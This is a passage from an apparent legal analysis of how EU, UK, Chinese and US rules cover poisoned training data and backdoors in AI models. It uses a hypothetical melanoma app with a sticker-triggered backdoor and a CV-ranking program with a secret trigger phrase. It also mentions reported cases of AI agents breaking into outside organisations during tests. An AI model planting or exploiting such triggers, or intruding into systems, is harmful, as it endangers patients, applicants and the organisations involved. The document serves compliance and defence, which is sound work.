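Companies that build on the model receive less information. Annex XII entitles them to know the type and provenance of the data and how it was curated, but does not mention measures to detect unsuitable sources. They could argue for more, because Article 53 requires the information to let them comply with their own obligations. For example, the maker of a high-risk system must, where appropriate, guard against poisoned pre-trained components, so it could reasonably ask what the developer did about poisoning. The developer could reply that the details are a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects.

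The public summary follows a Commission template. According to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, the summary gives an overview of the data and lists the main collections. For text and pictures taken from the web, the template asks for the most heavily used domain names, generally the top 10% by amount of content. Copyright holders can use this list to see whether a developer took their work, but it is much less useful for finding poisoned data. If an attacker spread 250 poisoned documents across small websites, the developer would not have to list any of those sites. If the documents were comments on a large news site, the summary would name only the site.

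Developers of open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data. The argument for the exemption is that outsiders can examine an open model themselves, but examination works poorly for backdoors, because nobody can find a hidden trigger by reading several billion parameters. An app maker that downloads an open model may therefore know less about where its data came from than one that pays for a closed model.

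### Extra duties for the most powerful models

Some general-purpose models count as having "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which a model with 70 billion parameters would reach after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The experts who drafted the Commission's code of practice on safety and security said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall into this group.

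These companies lose the open-source exemption and have further duties under Article 55.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the data (Annex XI) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
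| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the requirement, which covers conducting and documenting the tests. These tests are good at finding weaknesses that many different inputs expose, but much worse at finding a backdoor, because testers would have to happen to try the input that triggers it.

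A provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources. This duty probably doesn't cover all poisoning, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Souly and colleagues' experiments showed that small models are vulnerable to backdoors too, but the damage can be specific to advanced ones. A trigger that made a powerful model help someone build a biological weapon would clearly create a systemic risk, while one that made it misread photographs of moles probably would not.

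### Does cybersecurity include poisoned training data?

Article 55 also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't specify which attacks the provider must protect against.

A developer could argue that the duty in Article 55 concerns only theft and intrusion. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, names data poisoning and model poisoning, so the legislature knew these terms and left them out of Article 55. The wording of Article 55 also supports this reading, because it protects the model and the machines that hold it but does not mention the training data. Recital 115 lists the threats that providers should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft.

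The same recital also supports a broader reading, because it suggests that providers secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" (weights are the main kind of parameter) and, where appropriate, protect them throughout the model's life. Securing a dataset ordinarily means preventing unauthorised changes as well as copying. It would also be odd to require a provider to stop intruders from editing the finished parameters but not the training files, since either edit could plant the same backdoor.

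Whether Article 55 applies probably depends on who held the data at the time of the attack. If someone breaks into the developer's storage, or misuses an employee's account, and alters the training files, the developer has suffered an ordinary security failure and Article 55 should apply. If someone posts misleading pages on the open web and the developer's crawler collects them, nobody has entered the developer's systems or changed anything it held. Calling this a cybersecurity failure stretches the term, and a company facing a fine would have a good argument against it. Data from an outside labelling firm falls between these cases, because the change happens on the supplier's system before the developer receives the file.

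### What the code of practice says about tampering

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

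The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions bad training data in three places. In two of them, it gives reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as an example of how to gather information about a risk, and filtering and cleaning the data as an example of how to reduce one. A signatory may choose other methods.

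The third reference is firmer. As one of the measures against insiders, signatories undertake to reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". They may substitute another measure only if it achieves the same result, and they must justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This is the clearest commitment on poisoning that developers of the leading models have made under the Act. It does not specify how much data they must check or how, and a search for signs of an employee's edits may miss a web page that was false from the beginning.

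Other parts of the chapter fit poisoning less well. Its security commitment expressly covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download, and the commitment ends once the developer publishes the parameters. These limits make sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is already free, but not for sabotage, since a poisoned model can harm the people who rely on it even if a better one is available. The tampering check is part of this commitment, so an exempt developer doesn't have to carry it out.

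The chapter also describes a stronger attacker than poisoning requires. Signatories must plan for outsiders with the skills of roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million, but no existing access to the company. Someone who plants comments under news articles needs far less money and no access to the company. The background checks cover employees and contractors who might obtain access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control such access. They would not usually cover a contractor who only labels data at another firm.

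The chapter is most precise about incident reporting. A signatory must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The signatory must then investigate the root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. It must also tell companies that use or modify the model how to report incidents. These duties could help connect similar failures in different products, although each company would first have to realise that the model was involved.

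### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission could not enforce the chapter during its first year, when its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

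The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received one. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

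OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, including the intrusion at Hugging Face. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, states that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies and could open them in December or January.

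None of the reported incidents involves poisoned training data, so the AI Office has not yet shown publicly how it interprets Article 55 on data poisoning. It also has limited capacity to examine datasets. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

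### When someone else becomes the provider

The Act sometimes transfers the provider's duties to whoever changes a product after its first sale. Article 25(1) covers high-risk AI systems, meaning finished products such as the melanoma app. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider in any of three situations.

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If a pharmacy chain sells the melanoma app under its own brand, the chain becomes the provider, although it can agree by contract that the app maker will carry out the duties.
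- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A clinic that retrains the app on its own patients' photographs could fall under this rule, unless the app maker had planned for such retraining and the inspectors had assessed it.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that takes a general office chatbot and offers it to doctors for diagnosing moles would be an example.

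The new provider takes on the requirements for the whole system. The clinic that retrained the app would therefore have to account for the original 100,000 images as well as its own, even though it had never seen them. Article 25(2) eases this burden by requiring the first provider, which is no longer the provider of that particular system, to cooperate closely with the new one, supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if the first provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore use one sentence in its terms of use to avoid any duty under Article 25(2) to help a company that sells the chatbot to doctors.

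Article 25(3) covers AI safety components in certain regulated products. Suppose a manufacturer sells a laser for removing moles and buys the AI component that shuts off the beam in an emergency. If the component is high-risk and the manufacturer sells it with the laser under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the component's provider, whoever trained it.

These rules concern systems, and the Act is less clear about someone who modifies a general-purpose model. In 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing thought that anyone who fine-tuned such a model to create a new general-purpose model would probably become the new model's provider. Under the Commission's narrower 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to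 train the original model.

For example, if a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), and the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An app maker then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 labelled photographs. If each photograph takes up about 1,000 tokens and the software goes through the set three times, the fine-tuning involves 300 million tokens and about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.002% of the original compute. The app maker would need to do nearly 17,000 times as much training to pass the threshold.

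If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the rest.

Compute is a sensible measure of how much someone has added to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of how much harm they could do. Katie Paxton-Fear needed an hour to poison an open-weight model, which is far less than a third of any modern model's training. Under the one-third test, a person who plants a backdoor and uploads the altered model would not become its provider. The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so it could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant, such as one that removed a powerful model's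 safeguards.

### A melanoma app with an inherited backdoor

In a variation of the running case, the app maker's own data are clean. It fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100,000 photographs that independent dermatologists have labelled correctly. But before the model's developer gathered its pretraining data, an attacker had posted pictures online of melanomas beside blue stickers, with captions describing the moles as harmless. The model learned to associate the stickers with harmless moles. The fine-tuning photographs contained no stickers, so they never contradicted this association. (Further training can weaken a backdoor, but the case assumes that this one survives.) The finished app misses the patient's melanoma.

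The model's training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has only the duties in Article 53 unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The developer must describe where its pictures came from and how it filtered them. If it truthfully wrote that it had removed duplicates and illegal material, it has probably complied, even if it did nothing about poisoning. It would be in breach if it claimed checks it never made. If the model is open-source, the developer need not provide that description, although the Act may still require a written agreement with the app maker.

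If the developer had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, it would also have had to evaluate the model and protect it from attack. Even then, Article 55 is least likely to help in a case like this, where the captions were on public pages and nobody entered the developer's systems. If the developer had signed the code, it would have had to check its data for tampering, unless the model was exempt, and to report the patient's injury within 15 days of learning that the model was involved.

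The app maker is still the provider of the high-risk system, but its fine-tuning is far too small to make it the provider of the general-purpose model. Article 10 clearly applies to the app maker's 100,000 photographs, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the developer's pretraining data. Those data partly shape the app, but the app maker has no practical way to inspect trillions of tokens, and an open-source developer may not have kept a usable record of them.

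Article 15 is more helpful, since it expressly covers manipulated pre-trained components. The app maker could test for manipulation without access to anyone's training data, for example by photographing the same moles with and without common objects such as rulers, ink marks and stickers, and checking whether the answers change. This works here because stickers are common in clinics, but a thorough examination could still miss a trigger that nobody would think to test. Both companies might then have met all their duties under the Act even though the patient received the wrong answer.

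The clinic must use the app according to its instructions, have competent people oversee it and report serious problems. The clinic has no duty concerning the training data unless it modifies or rebrands the app. The websites that hosted the captions also have no such duty under these rules.

The app maker's position is weaker still if another company comes between it and the original developer. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes the general-purpose model for medical images in general, accidentally including poisoned examples, and offers the result for download. The original developer's documentation doesn't cover those examples, because they were added later. The firm used too little compute to become a provider of the model under the Commission's test, so it does not have to document its data under Article 53. It also sells no high-risk system. The app maker might learn nothing about the firm's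 data without a written agreement.

Enforcement is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the model's developer, and national authorities, which normally supervise the app maker. If a national authority cannot finish investigating an app because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The app maker can also complain to the AI Office about the developer, and Mätzler notes that there is now a dedicated channel for this.

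Article 53 already applies to the developer, but Articles 10 and 15 will not apply to the app maker until August 2028. If the app reaches clinics before then and the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require anyone to look for the backdoor.

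## Which other general laws protect training data from tampering?

Several EU laws besides the AI Act can require a company to protect its training data. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, the NIS 2 Directive covers the security of organisations in important sectors, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. These laws apply whether or not a company uses AI, and they were written mainly to address hacked networks and stolen records, so each covers only some kinds of data poisoning. Outside the EU, Britain has a voluntary code that addresses poisoning directly, and China limits how much unlawful content training data may contain.

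### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) binds manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks, design the product to withstand them, and fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. National authorities can then fine a manufacturer that breaches the main ones up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

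The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the melanoma app because it excludes medical devices, which have their own cybersecurity rules. Suppose instead that a company sells employers a program that ranks CVs, and an attacker has poisoned its training data so that any CV containing a certain odd phrase goes to the top. The AI Act treats such a program as high-risk. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act also applies depends on how employers get the program. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's final guidance of July 2026, software that a user downloads and installs is a product, but software that the user accesses while it runs elsewhere is not. If the company offered the program only through a website, it would have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, even though the backdoor would work just as well.

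The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect the integrity of "stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data" against unauthorised changes. This covers data that the product handles in use, such as a CV on its way to the employer's computer. It does not cover poisoning of the training data, because the model learned from that data before the product existed. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that the Commission does not count a manufacturer's internal systems, including those it uses to build software, as remote parts of the product. The Commission would probably treat a labelling platform the same way.

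The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is more useful. A backdoor is an exploitable vulnerability, so a manufacturer that knows of one must remove it before selling the program. The ban does not cover backdoors the manufacturer has not found, and how hard the manufacturer must look depends on its risk assessment. Recital 51 states that for high-risk AI systems this assessment should take account of data poisoning.

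The same recital explains the link with Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers attacks on high-risk systems. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that meets that Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies, must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the recruitment company can't use this route to avoid dealing with poisoning. The company would still have to satisfy the AI Act's rules on data quality, accuracy and robustness, which Article 12 doesn't change. The AI Act's duties for such a program start nine days before those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

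### Is a dataset or a model a "component"?

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence to ensure that other companies' components, including free and open-source ones, do not compromise the security of the products they are built into. If a dataset were a component, anyone who bought labelled data for such a product would have a legal duty to check it.

The definitions make it unlikely that labelled photographs used for training count as a component. A component is software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic system, and software is the part of such a system that "consists of computer code". The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* describes computer code as either machine code or source code, and both are instructions for a computer to carry out. A labelled photograph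 is not an instruction. The buyer also does not put the photographs into the product, which contains only the parameters produced by training on them.

A trained model is harder to classify. Its parameters are numbers, and on a literal reading numbers are not code either. But they do nothing without a program to run them, and developers often supply the two together. It would be strange if the buyer had to check the short program that loads the model but not the parameters that determine how it ranks CVs. A model supplied with its code is therefore probably a component, but it is unclear whether a file of parameters alone is one. According to Orrick, the Commission may yet issue guidance on how this law and the AI Act fit together.

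Even if the model is a component, due diligence may not uncover much. Recital 34 suggests that a manufacturer should consider one or more of four checks, depending on the risk: looking for the CE marking (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements), reviewing the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, and running additional security tests. A model with an undiscovered backdoor could pass the first three, since the backdoor would not be in any database. A recruitment company that downloads a model of uncertain origin should therefore run its own tests, but the law does not specify which.

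Each manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in its product. This inventory does not have to include a dataset that is not a component. If a data supplier discovered in 2028 that someone had altered its labels, the authorities could not use these inventories to find the products whose models were trained on those labels.

Someone who publishes a model for free, and doesn't otherwise make money from it, generally has no manufacturer's duties under this law. Hosting the files does not by itself make a website a distributor. The company that builds the model into its product is then responsible. If it finds a vulnerability, it must tell whoever maintains the model and share any fix it has developed.

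### Reporting a backdoor

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, the day the EU's reporting platform opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. They also cover products sold before 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

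A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This would cover an applicant who learned the secret phrase and put it in a CV. If an honest applicant used the phrase by chance, the ranking would be just as wrong, but that use would not itself be exploitation. The company might still have to report a severe incident, because that category includes events that could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions.

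The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which the Commission interprets as when an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. A few oddly ranked CVs would not be enough, and the company might need weeks of testing to establish that the cause was a backdoor rather than a weak model.

Once it knows, it can probably retrain the model on clean data without a new assessment of the program, because a security update that reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged is not a "substantial modification". An older program could therefore be repaired without becoming subject to all the 2027 requirements.

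### NIS 2 and the chain of suppliers

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) applies to organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare, energy, cloud computing and medical device manufacturing. It mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations, meaning those with at least 50 staff or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. Large organisations in the most critical sectors are generally "essential entities", and most of the others are "important entities". Both have the same security duties, but essential entities face closer supervision and higher fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Because NIS 2 is a directive, companies follow the national laws that implement it. Member states had to pass those laws by October 2024, but many were late.

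Article 21 requires these organisations to take technical, operational and organisational measures to protect the systems they use. The directive's definition of a system includes the data stored in it, and an "incident" is any event that compromises the data's availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. If someone changes training data labels stored on a covered company's server, that is an incident even if every machine keeps running normally.

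Organisations must also manage the security of their supply chains, but only for their direct suppliers and service providers. They have to consider each supplier's particular weaknesses and the quality of its security practices, including how it develops its products. In the melanoma case, the clinic would assess the app maker, the app maker would assess the developer, and the developer would assess the data supplier. But NIS 2 may not apply to the developer, because training AI models is not in itself a listed activity. A developer that offers its model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, however. Selling labelled images is not a listed activity either. The app maker can fill this gap by requiring the developer, in their contract, to check the data supplier.

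Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents, with a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. If the app maker found that someone had changed labels on its own servers to mark melanomas as harmless, it would probably have to report this even if the app had not yet misdiagnosed anyone. If the change happened at the supplier, it is much less clear that the app maker has had an incident, since its own systems stored exactly the file it received.

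### When an altered label is a personal data breach

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Under Article 5, organisations must keep this data accurate for its purpose and protect it against unauthorised processing and accidental loss or damage. Article 32 requires technical and organisational security measures suited to the risks, including unlawful alteration. The duty to secure data applies both to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and to a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf.

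Changing "melanoma" to "harmless" on an identifiable patient's photograph makes that patient's health data inaccurate. It can also be a personal data breach, which the GDPR defines as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data. This covers a dishonest contractor as well as an outsider with a stolen password, because Article 32 requires organisations to ensure that people with access use the data only as instructed. The GDPR is clearer about insiders than the AI Act, which uses the phrase "unauthorised third parties".

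All this depends on whether anyone can identify the patient. A hospital that takes a close-up of a mole often keeps a key linking the picture's code to a medical record, so the patient may be identifiable even with no name attached. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that such coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. The same label could therefore be personal data for a supplier that can obtain the key but not for a developer that cannot.

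If the supplier can identify the patients, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. The false labels alone might pose little risk to the pictured patients, because the attacker changed only the training copy and the hospital still treats them according to its own correct records. In that case, the supplier would only have to record the breach internally. However, someone who could edit the labels could also view the pictures, and a leak of health data is harder to treat as low-risk. If the false labels fed back into the hospital's records, the risk would be high and the controller would have to warn the patients too.

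Data protection law does little to prevent poisoning with fabricated data. An attacker who adds computer-generated pictures of skin moles to a training set, or publishes web pages about an imaginary disease, has not altered anyone's personal data.

Authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 5, and half those amounts for breaches of Article 32.

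### Can the injured patient claim under the GDPR?

Under Article 82, "any person" who suffers financial, physical or emotional damage because of an infringement of the GDPR has a right to compensation. The patient with the missed melanoma has suffered serious damage, but the attacker altered other people's data. The article's wording is broad enough to include the patient, although the recital that explains it refers to "data subjects", the people the data is about. A claim based on the supplier's poor security would therefore be uncertain, even if the patient could trace the injury to the false labels.

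The patient might have a better argument against the clinic. The photograph taken there and the app's answer are the patient's own health data, and the answer "harmless" was wrong. The clinic would reply that it accurately recorded the app's prediction and had no reason to doubt it. Under Article 82, the clinic avoids liability if it proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

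The Court of Justice considered that defence in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The controller is not excused merely because a criminal caused the damage. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The people pictured in the training set, if they worry that an intruder saw their photographs, might therefore have a simpler claim than the patient whose cancer the model missed.

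### Would the pending EU reform change this?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that organisations already have to inform the people affected when a breach meets this high-risk threshold. EU data protection authorities support both the new threshold and the 96-hour deadline, according to the summary of their joint opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

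An altered label could still be a breach under the proposal, but authorities would hear about fewer such breaches. The supplier in the melanoma case might have to notify today because it is unclear who saw the pictures, but might not have to under the new threshold.

The Commission also wanted the GDPR to state that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The data protection authorities opposed a new definition, and the EU's member states decided in October 2026 to keep the existing one, with clearer wording on when someone is identifiable. *EDPS v SRB* would therefore remain an important guide. The member states also want each country to have its own entry point for incident reports, instead of a single European one (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start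 until Parliament has agreed its own position, so the 72-hour rule stands for now.

### Britain's code for AI security

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from designing a system securely to disposing of its data. The code is voluntary, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring it. Within each principle, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code, and "should" marks a recommendation.

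The code realistically assumes that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Developers who train on public data must therefore document where the data came from, how they obtained them and how the model uses them. The records should include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that an attacker controlled a website for two weeks in March, the developer can check whether it collected pages from that site then. None of the EU laws discussed so far requires such detailed records of web data.

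Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A buyer who compares hashes can detect model poisoning after release, but not a backdoor that was already present when the developer calculated the hash.

The code also has a category for "data custodians", who control access to data and the data's integrity. A labelling company fits this description well. Custodians must protect training data from unauthorised access and, like developers, check the data they hold.

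ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Companies outside Britain can cite the standard in contracts, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### China's numerical limits

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Providers must use data from lawful sources and take steps to improve the data's accuracy and authenticity. They must also write clear labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of the labels.

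A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for these duties. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must assess a sample of it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy" information, an official category that includes political as well as criminal content. The provider must check the data again after collection, against the same limit. For the overall safety assessment, people must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Automated tools must examine at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%. A national standard developed from this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Such standards are formally recommendations, but the authorities use them when they review a service before its launch.

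These limits do little against data poisoning. The 5% limit is more than 30,000 times the share of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their largest model. The checks also look for forbidden content, which a mislabeled photograph of a mole does not contain.

Two lesser-known rules in the Chinese document would do more to protect against tampering. The same person must not both label data and review the labels for the same task. A provider must not use purchased data unless the seller can give commitments, with supporting evidence, about the data's source, quality and security. If the melanoma developer had followed these rules, the attacker would have needed to get past a second person, and the developer would have had written information about who could edit the labels. But the rules would not have applied to the developer even in China, because its model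 classifies pictures for clinics and does not generate content for the public.

### Who faces what in the melanoma case

Suppose all four businesses are in the EU. The supplier can link the pictures to patients, but the developer can't. The app maker has 80 staff, and the clinic belongs to a hospital group with 400.

The developer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act are the least certain. The Act excludes products covered by the medical device rules, but a model sold as a component is not necessarily a medical device in its own right. The medical device rules may apply directly to a model marketed specifically for diagnosing skin cancer. If the developer instead sells a general image classifier that the app maker adapts, the Cyber Resilience Act probably applies.

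| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS 2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Probably not, because a dataset is not computer code | No, because selling labelled images is not a listed activity | Yes. It must keep the labels accurate and secure, and record or report the breach |
| Developer | Probably, if it sells the model with its code and the model is not itself a medical device. Reporting applies now, the rest from December 2027 | Usually not | Not for the training images, since it cannot identify the patients |
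| App maker | No, because the app is a medical device | Yes, as a medical device manufacturer. It must consider the developer's security | Only for patient data it handles, such as photographs that clinics send through its servers |
| Clinic | No, because it only uses the app | Yes, as a healthcare provider. It must consider the app maker's security | Yes, for its own patients' photographs and results |

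The attacker changed the labels through accounts the supplier ran, but of these three laws, only the GDPR requires the supplier to protect the labels. If the hospital had removed every realistic means of identifying the patients before handing over the pictures, the supplier would have no such duty under any of the three.

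## What do the regulators of medicine, finance and vehicles require?

Medical device makers, banks and car makers had specialised regulators long before the AI Act, and several of those regulators' rules already affect training data. For example, the EU's device rules have required secure software development since 2021, while Article 15 of the AI Act will not bind the maker of the melanoma app until August 2028. The sector rules are also more concrete than the AI Act about suppliers, inspections and incident reports. They contain much less about data poisoning, and the clearest discussion of it is in a non-binding American draft.

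### Medical devices in the EU

The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must also protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. This second duty concerns the device itself, so it covers a break-in to the melanoma app on a clinic's computer, but probably not the misuse of a labelling account a year before the app existed. The duty to develop software securely applies earlier, because training the model is part of developing the software. A manufacturer whose model depends on bought labels should therefore include tampering in its risk analysis, although the Regulation does not mention training data.

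The manufacturer's quality system must cover how it chooses and controls suppliers. Notified bodies must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and can visit suppliers and subcontractors where appropriate. An inspector could in principle ask the labelling company who had permission to change a diagnosis. But the app maker has no contract with that company, so it would need to arrange access through the developer.

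The Regulation also requires clinical evidence that the device works. A clinical study can be a better test than the developer's own because it can compare the app's answers with laboratory results instead of the tampered labels. Suppose a study includes 200 patients with melanoma, and nurses put a blue sticker beside four of the moles. An untampered app that catches 95% of melanomas would find about 190 of them, and the poisoned app about 186. With 200 patients, chance can move the result by three percentage points either way, so a two-point drop would not stand out. But the poisoned app would miss all four moles with stickers. An untampered app that missed each melanoma independently with a probability of 5% would miss those four in only one study out of 160,000. A reviewer could therefore find the attack by checking what the missed cases have in common, but not from the overall result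 alone.

Once the AI Act's requirements apply, manufacturers will have to satisfy both the Act and the medical device rules. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official guidance on combining them, explains that manufacturers can use the same quality system, technical documentation and assessment for both, provided these fully cover each law. High-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class under the device rules.

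The relation between the AI Act and medical device law may still change. Besides using its power to limit overlapping duties, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to apply the AI Act's requirements to medical devices only indirectly, through later additions to device law. Article 15 would then no longer bind the app maker, and its explicit reference to data poisoning would be lost unless the Commission added a similar one to the device rules.

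### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most diagnostic software before anyone can sell it in the United States. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required applicants to show how they will keep a "cyber device" secure. The term covers devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the FDA's final guidance on these duties, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port counts as able to connect.

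The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure, release security updates, and supply an inventory of the device's software. The FDA's examples of related systems include update servers and connections to hospital networks, which matter when the device is in use. Another company's labelling platform is very different from these examples. The software inventory would not ordinarily list the training images.

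A separate rule, the FDA's quality regulation, covers supplier control. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to ensure that suppliers meet the manufacturer's requirements. This duty is binding, but its effect depends on what those requirements are. If the app maker's contract does not specify who may edit labels, the developer could use unchecked labels without breaching it. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider supply chain threats when they analyse a device's security, which is a good reason to include labelling in the contract.

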